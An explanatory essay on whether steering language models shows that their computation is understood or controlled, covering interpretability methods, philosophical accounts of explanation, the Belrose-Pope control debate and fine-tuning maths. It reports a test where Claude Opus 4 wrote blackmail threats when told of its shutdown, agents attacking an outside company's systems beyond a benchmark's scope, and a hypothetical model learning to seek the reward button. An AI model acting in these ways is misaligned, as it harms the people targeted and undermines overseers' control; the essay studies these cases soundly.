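# Does steering a language model's behaviour show that its internal computation is understood?

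## What is the difference between steering a model and understanding it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and produces a likely continuation, one short piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their makers trained further to hold a conversation. Steering a model means changing its output on purpose, for example to get shorter answers, more refusals or a different position on a political question. For researchers who study a model's internals, understanding it means knowing how it computes that output. People steer models every day, but this kind of understanding is much rarer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

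### How a language model produces text

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a set of course notes on steering, gives a typical length of 768 to 12,288 numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. Its attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. Its other step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. Writing $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

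$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 0.4 and "sofa" 0.1. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

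Weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP steps. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the vectors $h$, which the model computes afresh for each text.

A language model starts with random weights. In training, it predicts the next token in a great many texts, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this millions of times. No engineer decides what a particular weight is for, so anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication and still have no idea why the model gave its answer.

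### Three ways to steer

Prompting changes the model's input text. A company can put standing instructions ahead of every conversation, or a user can include a few example answers for the model to imitate, which researchers call few-shot prompting. The weights stay the same, but different text produces different activations. Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method and often works very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals, although models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets long.

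Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, sometimes only a few hundred. Developers also use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

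Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is running, without changing the prompt or the weights. It usually starts with two contrasting sets of prompts. The Northeastern notes, for example, pair "Tell me how to bake cookies" with an instruction to refuse to tell. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, averages the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at some layer, at a chosen strength, pushes the output towards one side of the contrast.

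None of these methods requires knowing what the model's parts compute. Prompting needs a way to enter text, fine-tuning needs examples and a measure of error, and activation steering needs access to the activations and two sets of prompts. Someone who steers a model may also understand it, but showing that would take separate evidence.

### What a mechanistic explanation looks like

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply such evidence. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and tests causes by intervening on them, so correlation alone does not qualify. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use a more demanding definition, under which the field translates a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. They borrow a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the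 engineer has all the machine code and wants to recover something like the source code.

The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a property of the input or of the planned output that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. One feature might be "this text is about Texas". Barez and colleagues add that a feature's activity must correlate with the presence of the concept, and that changing this activity must change the behaviour connected with the concept. Many neurons, the individual units of the network, respond to several unrelated things instead of representing one such property each, which makes researchers' work harder.

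To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of candidate features, nearly all of them zero. In the Northeastern example 768 numbers become 16,384. A second half of the autoencoder rebuilds the original vector from the list, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

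where $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one, $z$ the long list, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise entries that are not zero. Somebody still has to work out what each candidate feature corresponds to and whether the model makes any use of it.

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) or MLPs, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Activation patching is a standard way to test whether a component belongs in one. The researcher runs the model on one text, replaces the component's activations with those from a run on another text, and measures how much the output changes. If it doesn't change, the component probably contributed little to that output, unless another component can compensate for it.

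Researchers use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and different tests in different papers. It also warns researchers against treating the fact that they can read a piece of information out of a model's activations as evidence that they can control the behaviour.

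Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised, but the researchers found features representing that Dallas is in Texas, connected to a separate group representing that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result is convincing because, if the model had stored "Dallas, so Austin" as a single item, exchanging the state should not have produced the other state's capital.

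*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces almost the same question through Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, using a different method that goes down to individual attention heads and MLPs. It also finds features that identify the city of Dallas. But in one path, the model matches "state" with "containing" and then marks "Dallas" with a feature whose automatically generated label is "predictable continuations", which explains much less than "Texas" would. Anthropic acknowledges that its own method has limits too. Even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

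### Shifting, predicting, controlling, explaining

Suppose a bakery owner thinks the chat assistant on her shop's website sounds stiff. She adds a line to its prompt telling it to sound cheerful, asks it five questions about cakes and opening hours, and gets five cheerful answers. What has she achieved?

She has changed the model's output, though a careful tester would want somewhat more than five answers, because the model picks its tokens at random and some replies would have been cheerful anyway. A proper test would repeat the same questions many times with and without the new line, and perhaps with an irrelevant line of similar length. For a steering vector, the equivalent check is to add a random vector and see whether it works just as well. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, adds two further tests for interventions on activations: whether reversing the intervention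 reverses the effect, and whether a stronger intervention has a larger effect. Passing all of these tests makes a strong case that the intervention caused the change, but they cover only the one behaviour the experimenter set out to change.

Now a customer writes that the almond croissant has given her daughter a rash. The owner never considered whether the assistant would be cheerful about that too, so she has no forecast, and a cheerful reply would be an off-target effect, a change she did not intend. Predicting the effects of a shift means forecasting such cases correctly. The evidence that someone can do this is a record of forecasts, written down before the test, about inputs not used to design the intervention and about behaviours that should not change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats prediction as the strongest test of a claimed understanding, because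 the claim can then visibly fail.

People can predict a model's behaviour well without looking inside it. Someone who had watched a thousand AI shop assistants run on cheerful prompts could probably predict how another would behave. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) aims to predict a model's response to new inputs, not the effects of intervening on its parts. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation contributes anything by comparing how often people forecast correctly with and without it. They also cite a discouraging result for current tools, in which AI agents equipped to read a model's activations predicted its behaviour under changed conditions no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

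Control asks for more than a good forecast, since a person may foresee a failure and be unable to prevent it. It is the ability to make a model behave as specified across situations, including ones nobody has tested. The bakery owner does not yet have a specification. "Cheerful, except when a customer is upset or unwell" would be a start. She would then have to test it in other languages, in long conversations and against people who try to talk the assistant out of it, and check that its statements about allergens have stayed accurate. For interventions on activations, Zhang sets out six separate measures:

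- reachability, or whether the intervention can bring about the target behaviour at all
- signed reversal
- dose response
- feedback controllability
- off-target preservation, or whether other behaviour stays as it was
- held-out reuse, or whether the same intervention works on new cases

In exploratory experiments on four kinds of task, the interventions' pattern of results across these measures varied by task, so a good result on one measure is no substitute for testing the others. For untested situations, a developer needs good reason to believe that they resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error.

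Explaining the computation is different again, and the tests for it concern the model's parts. The survey describes tests of whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. If disabling the circuit reduces that to 18%, the circuit's necessity score is $1 - 18/90 = 0.8$. If researchers instead keep the circuit and overwrite the activations of everything outside it, and the model still gets 63% right, the sufficiency score is $63/90 = 0.7$.

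The survey's other tests check whether disabling the circuit leaves unrelated behaviour intact, how much of the target behaviour the circuit accounts for, and whether the finding holds when researchers reword the prompts or rerun the method. An explanation should also let people predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs better than they could without it. Circuits rarely do well on all of these tests. The survey estimates that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, and a model may have redundant pathways that take over when researchers disable the main one.

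Asking a model how it reached an answer does not count as a test of whether its computation is understood. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But Anthropic had found that Claude used two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit.

A successful steering experiment is useful evidence of causal influence, but it does not explain the model's computation. The added vector may act on several features at once, or produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use, and the change in output would look the same. Even explanations based on much more evidence can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving small networks trained on group operations from algebra. One team published an account of the algorithm the networks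 had learned, another judged it incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third then showed that both accounts were incomplete.

The bakery owner has none of this, and she hardly needs it to choose the tone of a cake shop. Having it would not necessarily give her control, either. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Being able to read a signal is even less of a guarantee of control. Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction in a model's activations that separates real entities from invented ones without error, but it lies at about 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, to the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. For a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in formatting marks, a single direction could both detect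 the behaviour and switch it.

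## Why would anyone infer understanding or control from steerability?

In most of engineering, the people who can adjust a machine at will are the people who know how it works. Someone who makes an aeroplane climb faster on the same fuel can usually say why the change worked, and a programmer who fixes a fault has normally found the line that caused it. So when a company retunes its chat assistant over a weekend to flatter people less, it is natural to assume that somebody there understands the assistant, or at any rate has it under control. These are two different inferences. The first, argument (A), runs:

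1. Developers can change a model's outputs at will.
2. Nobody can change a system's outputs at will without knowing how the system produces them.
3. So developers know how models produce their outputs.

Argument (B) starts from the same place:

1. Developers can change a model's outputs at will.
2. Being able to change a system's outputs at will is what controlling it means.
3. So developers control their models.

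In both arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people dispute premise 1 if "at will" means only that a developer can get a different answer to a question she has chosen. The premise is less certain if "at will" means changing that answer and nothing else, because training aimed at one value can shift others. But most of the disagreement is about whether steering a system requires knowing how it works, and whether steering amounts to control.

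### Andreessen Horowitz and the "black box"

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asserted the conclusion of (A) in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) addresses the complaint that AI models are black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Casado wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but did not say which advances.

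Casado was defending open-source AI, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. He argued that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people look through the code for flaws. The comparison works only if the black-box problem has a solution. Volunteers can see what a line of code is for by reading it, but they can't do that with a model's weights, which are just numbers.

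The firm made almost the same claim in a 2023 briefing to the US President and in a later submission to the UK Parliament. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, collect the reactions in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, also conceded this, explaining that he hadn't proofread it and didn't much care about that issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no correction sent to either government.

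We learn little from this about whether (A) is a good argument. Casado asserted its conclusion without giving premises, and his statement does not mention steering.

### What developers say they know

The best testimony against that conclusion comes from developers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own models, and that they are right to be. Nobody programs a language model to use one word rather than another when it summarises a financial document, the way somebody programs a food delivery app to let customers tip the driver. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses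 the species, the watering and the trellis, but the model's mechanisms form during training.

The same essay describes a successful case of steering, in which Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and amplified it, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. By then Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei guessed that there might be a billion or more in total. He evidently sees no conflict between amplifying one feature and admitting ignorance about most of the others, so he rejects premise 2 of (A).

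Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. They write that interpretability research has not reached a thousandth of that level of understanding. They say they did not calculate this figure, so it is best read as a strong opinion.

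They also give an example of steering that does rest on knowledge of a model's workings. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked at which activations were strongest when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, made this mistake, and found that some of them usually responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates or to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, though he noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. A developer could also have corrected the answer by training the model on a few hundred decimal comparisons, without learning that activations for Bible verses were involved in the mistake.

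Some critics of the industry think the mystery of language models is exaggerated. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that we do know how the models work, since they associate words in a vector space and produce text that fits the prompt. He discusses a test in which Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model wrote blackmail threats, which Salvaggio attributes to a prompt that set up a blackmail scenario. That may well be right, but "the model produces text that fits the prompt" describes the other 16% of runs equally well, so it does not explain why a given run went one way or the other.

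Salvaggio grants that it is still unclear how the model's internal connections produce particular associations, and that engineers cannot precisely control them. So he disagrees with Amodei less than it seems. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), a blog post by the venture capital firm SignalFire and not a research source, explains that researchers understand the mathematical operations and the training procedure, but not the function that a trained model has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, not quantum fields.

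### Cabbages and aspirin

In a footnote to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers two counterexamples to premise 2 of (A) as a general rule about technology. In the first, a breeder selects cabbages that need less water and notices after some generations that the stalks have all turned a strange colour. She has changed the plant as she intended, but she may have no idea why the stalks changed, and finding out could take decades of research. The second is that many drugs work although nobody knows how, even after great efforts to find out.

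There are many such cases in history. Farmers improved their crops for thousands of years before anybody knew about genes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it to bring down fevers for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Farmers could improve crops by measuring how plants varied and keeping the best ones, and doctors could learn how to use aspirin from records of doses and outcomes. So premise 2 is false as a general rule, and (A) fails unless something special about language models makes the premise true of them.

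People may infer understanding from steerability because developers have full access to a model's internals. A developer can view every weight and activation, and can rerun the same input from exactly the same starting state as often as she likes. Nineteenth-century breeders could not inspect a cabbage's genes, and doctors cannot record every molecular event in a patient. This access is a large advantage in looking for an explanation, but it does not provide one. A modern breeder can sequence a cabbage's whole genome and still not know why the stalks are purple. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that biologists understand organs far better than AI researchers understand models, even though biologists cannot read out the positions of all the atoms in an organ.

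Access to the weights makes premise 2 less plausible for models than it was for cabbages. Breeders wait for variation to appear and choose among the results. A training algorithm uses the weights to calculate which way to adjust each one, so the developer can steer the model more precisely without having to learn what any weight does.

The analogies also fail because they understate the danger of AI. In a discussion of the online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter objected that people can put limits on the danger from a drug or a plant, but can't assume such limits for an AI system more intelligent than its developers. A drug does not endanger people who never take it, and a new cabbage will not resist its grower in ways that other cabbages don't. Even within those limits, plants can still cause harm. American breeders released the Lenape potato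 in the 1960s because it made excellent crisps, and withdrew it a few years later when it turned out to contain too much of a natural toxin.

Another commenter on the same essay made a better case for the developers. Engineers don't track every swirl in a rocket's exhaust and can do little to redirect it once it is burning, but they can redesign the rocket. Similarly, developers can shape a model through its training data, often with predictable results. For instance, the commenter predicted that every language model that is good at chess will have been trained on a lot of chess. People who can make such predictions know something about language models, but whether that knowledge counts as understanding depends on what an explanation is.

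### Two philosophical accounts of explanation

The most serious defence of (A) comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. On this view, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. The intervention must alone determine X, overriding whatever normally does, must affect Y only through X, and must be independent of the other causes of Y.

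Take a developer who trains one copy of a model on 300 answers written by conservatives and another copy on 300 neutral answers of similar length, and then gives both copies the same political questionnaire. Write $D$ for the training data and $Y$ for the answers. If the two copies answer differently, she has shown that

$$P\big(Y \mid do(D = d_1)\big) \neq P\big(Y \mid do(D = d_0)\big),$$

where $do$ is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside instead of merely observing its value. With more data sets she can say how the answers would have changed with 100 examples, or with examples from socialists. By Woodward's standard this is explanatory knowledge. It would be odd to deny it the name, because a good deal of respected science has the same form. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer well before anyone could trace the steps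 from smoke to tumour.

On this reading, premise 2 of (A) is close to true. Nobody can reliably change a model's outputs without knowing which interventions change them, and that knowledge is a kind of understanding. But the conclusion is then much weaker than the original one, since the developer need only know how the answers depend on the training data, not how the model produces them.

Under Woodward's conditions, changing a model's behaviour does not by itself show which internal change was responsible. Suppose a developer says that she changed a model's political values and that its answers changed as a result. She directly changed only the training data. The data may have altered the answers by changing something that deserves the name "values", by strengthening a habit of imitating a certain kind of writer, or by making the model more likely to agree with whatever the questionnaire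 puts forward. She has not intervened on any of these separately, so her experiment can't show which of them changed the answers.

On his account, explanation also comes in degrees. He calls a generalisation invariant over the range of interventions and circumstances in which it stays true, and it explains only within that range. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only until the weight is too heavy. The developer's rule about her 300 examples also has limits, and she will not know where they are until she tests for them.

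Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, accepts much of Woodward's account of causation, but in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) he also requires an explanation of how a system works to describe the system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. To show that a part belongs to the mechanism, a researcher must be able to change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and to change the part's activity by intervening on the behaviour as a whole. Fine-tuning on its own does not meet this demand, since it doesn't single out any part. A steering vector comes closer, because it acts inside the network. But the experimenter still doesn't know which components normally write to the vector's direction or read from it, and so doesn't know the organisation Craver requires an explanation to describe.

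Craver uses the example of the nerve impulse. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce its shape very accurately by describing how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane at different voltages. They warned that the equations did not show how the membrane controlled the flow of ions. Later researchers found that it does so through ion channels, proteins that open and close to let particular ions through. Craver thinks the equations were at best a sketch of an explanation until these channels were discovered. A follower of Woodward can answer that the equations already explained a great deal, since people could use them to work out what would happen at other voltages.

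Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply demands like Craver's to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They define mechanistic interpretability as the production of explanations that are:

- model-level, meaning that they are about the trained network and not the larger system around it
- ontic, meaning that they refer to things that are really in the network, and are more than a story that satisfies the listener
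- causal-mechanistic, meaning that they give the steps from input to output
- falsifiable, meaning that a test could show them to be wrong

They also want an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations, because an explanation can fit the final answers and still be wrong. Claude's account of adding by the schoolbook method, for example, fits every correct sum but misdescribes the computation. The developer's rule about 300 conservative answers is causal and falsifiable, but it has no intermediate steps to check against the activations.

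The disagreement over what counts as an explanation matters in practice. Someone who knows what a spring is made of can estimate the weight that will ruin it before hanging anything on it, but someone who knows only the rule about stretching has to keep adding weights and watching. Watching for failures is good enough for a bakery's chat assistant. It is less attractive where the first failure would do serious harm, and most of the argument about control concerns such cases.

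### Is steering a kind of control?

The best-known argument that AI can be controlled is "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They argue that if we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, we could compute the exact changes to its synapses that would produce the behaviour we wanted. Parents and teachers can only work from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes" because we can use the direct method on them.

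Nate Soares took this for a claim about understanding. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he replied that having a model's weights is very different from knowing what goes on inside it, and that interpretability research is too slow to provide that knowledge in time. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that an optimiser that can use a system's internals controls the system better than one that cannot, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. So a leading advocate of control denies premise 2 of (A) as firmly as Amodei does.

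Byrnes was tired of arguing about whether models are "black boxes" or "white boxes" and suggested dropping the terms and accepting two facts. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it did not output "banana". And anyone who trains a model can read all its weights and run the training algorithm on them, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. He thought that neither fact should settle anyone's view of the danger, though either could be part of a longer argument.

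That longer argument depends on premise 2 of (B), and Belrose and Pope's own words suggest that they do not fully accept it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, quotes their thesis that AI "will remain much more controllable than humans". This only compares AI with people, so it does not establish (B)'s conclusion that developers control their models. A horse is more controllable than a bear, but its rider doesn't always know why it has stopped, which is why the interpretability researcher Josh Batson, talking to Lawfare, compared language models to horses.

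Sam Marks, another safety researcher, conceded in a comment on the same post that developers have advantages with neural networks that nobody has with people, including access to the internals, better control over inputs and rewards, and better conditions for experiments. He thought that an AI system should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements, and he was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much more intelligent than the cleverest humans. His doubts were about systems well beyond that level that behave well in a laboratory and are then deployed where people can't easily monitor them.

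Some people cite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that AI is hard to control. Belrose and Pope reply that a jailbreak is itself a method of controlling AI. Marks answers that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text, and it does so under slight pressure, the developer has failed, even though the attacker has succeeded. Another commenter defended Belrose and Pope's essay by saying that a human is still in charge in such cases, since the model does not jailbreak itself. That is true, but it doesn't help the developer. Marks's objection applies to much simpler systems too. A safe that opens for anyone who knows the trick is a bad safe because it is so easy to open. If control means getting the behaviour that the developer specified, a model that everyone can steer may be under less control than one that is harder to steer.

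Marks also describes how steering could appear to work perfectly and still miss its target. Suppose people reward a model by pressing a thumbs-up button, and during training they press it exactly when they are happy with an answer. A model that learned to aim at making people happy and a model that learned to aim at getting the button pressed will then give the same answers. They will behave differently only later, if the second one finds another way to get the button pressed. Marks did not think it obvious which of the two training would produce. Successful steering in the tested cases can't show which one it was, because both models would respond the same way in those cases.

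Soares makes a related point about evolution, which shaped animals to reproduce but eventually produced humans, who invented birth control. He writes in his reply that if someone trains squirrels to reproduce and they do it well, we learn very little about what smarter squirrels would do. Pope rejects the analogy because he thinks biological evolution differs from neural network training in exactly the respects that explain what happened to humans. Marks agrees that evolution is in many ways a misleading guide. The thumbs-up case is stronger because it doesn't depend on evolution.

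Belrose and Pope's answer about more advanced systems is that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next. Greenblatt thinks this works if every generation can make sure that its successor shares its aims. It may not work if a generation can only monitor its successor closely enough to get useful work out of it safely. Byrnes worried instead that the essay's evidence, which comes from language models, would not carry over to an AI that keeps changing its own weights as it works, because experiments on such a system would be out of date as soon as it learned something new. Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that developers could let the system keep learning during the experiments and watch what happens. That would help as long as what it learns in the experiments resembles what it learns afterwards.

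OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the idea of control without understanding by comparing language models to people. In a remark quoted by Salvaggio, he said that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron, yet we know that people can follow rules, and we can ask them to explain themselves. The point about rules is fair, but the point about explanations applies poorly to language models, given how Claude explained its arithmetic.

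By September 2026 the news site Axios was making the inference in the opposite direction. Its *Behind the Curtain* reported that the people building AI cannot fully control it "because they don't fully understand it". Its main example was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents meant to be solving a coding benchmark attacked an outside company's systems instead. One agent's reasoning included a note that this was outside the intended scope and that other agents were doing it too. The incident is strong evidence against the conclusion of (B), since OpenAI can steer its models as easily as anyone can. It is weaker evidence that a lack of understanding caused the loss of control. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Axios also quotes, wrote that checking models for bad aims is getting very hard and will need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. He may be right, but doctors prescribed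 aspirin with good results for seventy years without knowing how it worked, so a lack of understanding does not by itself explain a loss of control.

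## How can training change a model's answers when nobody knows how it computes them?

Suppose a developer wants a language model to agree more often with right-wing statements about economics, such as "Taxes on companies are too high". She can probably do this in an afternoon by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred examples, without knowing which parts of the model produce the answers.

### Fine-tuning step by step

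The developer first writes examples that pair a prompt with the answer she wants, in this case 300 right-wing statements about economics, each followed by "Agree". This step requires the most knowledge, because she has to choose statements that represent her aim and label each one correctly. If she labels twenty wrongly, the model will learn from those too. But she doesn't need to know whether the model has a feature for taxes, or which layer to look for it in.

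The software then runs the model on the prompts and measures its error, called the loss. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the wanted answer, $N$ the number of examples and $\theta$ all the model's weights together. If the model gives "Agree" a probability of 0.27, that example adds $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, to the loss. At a probability of 0.73 it adds only 0.31. Nothing else about the model enters the formula, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they compute them.

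The software then calculates the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It does this by backpropagation, an algorithm that starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. The calculation uses weights and activations throughout the model, but the developer doesn't have to look at any of them.

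Finally, the software moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the rule, which in slightly fuller notation is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_k).$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ updates, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The same rule updates every weight, whether it helps to represent taxes or to place commas. The developer can choose the learning rate and when to stop by trial and error, checking the model's answers to statements she kept out of the training set.

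Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the adapted weight matrix as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the added term. Because the rank $r$ is small, $B$ and $A$ together have far fewer entries than $W_0$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. On GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, LoRA reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. The developer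 also has to choose a rank and decide which matrices get an adapter, but she can do this by trial and error too.

### Training on preferences

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes advantage of this, but it needs a second model to score the answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this scoring model is hard to train well, and that a bad one can do great damage to the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do without it. The method, DPO for short, trains the language model directly on the pairs, with the loss

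$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

The preferred answer is $y_+$ and the rejected one is $y_-$. The model being trained assigns them the probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns them $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely than the original model did, or the rejected answer less likely.

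Preference training also uses a gradient to make small updates to the model. Someone has to know which of two answers is better, but doesn't have to be able to say why. This is convenient, but it also means the developer may not know what she is teaching. If the people who compare answers tend to pick the longer one, the model will probably become long-winded, even if everyone thought they were rewarding helpfulness.

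### An example with two weights

A toy model is enough to show what training on outputs leaves open. It reads a political statement and computes an agreement score,

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

and then agrees with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the statement is about economics and 0 if it isn't. The input $x_2$ is 1 if the statement is right-coded, meaning typical of the political right, whatever its subject. Both weights start at −0.5. "Taxes on companies are too high" is right-coded and about economics, so both inputs are 1, the score is −1 and the model agrees with probability 0.27. The developer wants to raise the score to +1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

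Any two weights that add up to 1 will do. Training could raise only the economics weight and end at (1.5, −0.5), or it could raise both weights equally and end at (0.5, 0.5). All the training statements are right-coded and about economics, so these two pairs of weights give the same answer to every one of them and have exactly the same loss. They give different answers to other statements:

| Statement | Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | Before training | Weights (1.5, −0.5) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
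|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-coded, economics | (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Right-coded, crime | (0, 1) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Not right-coded, economics | (1, 0) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the model becomes more likely to agree with right-coded statements about crime, although the developer never mentioned crime. With weights of (1.5, −0.5), its answers on crime don't change, but it agrees with almost any statement about economics, including that companies should pay more tax. The developer presumably wanted neither result. To do exactly what she wanted, the model would need a third weight for statements that are both right-coded and about economics.

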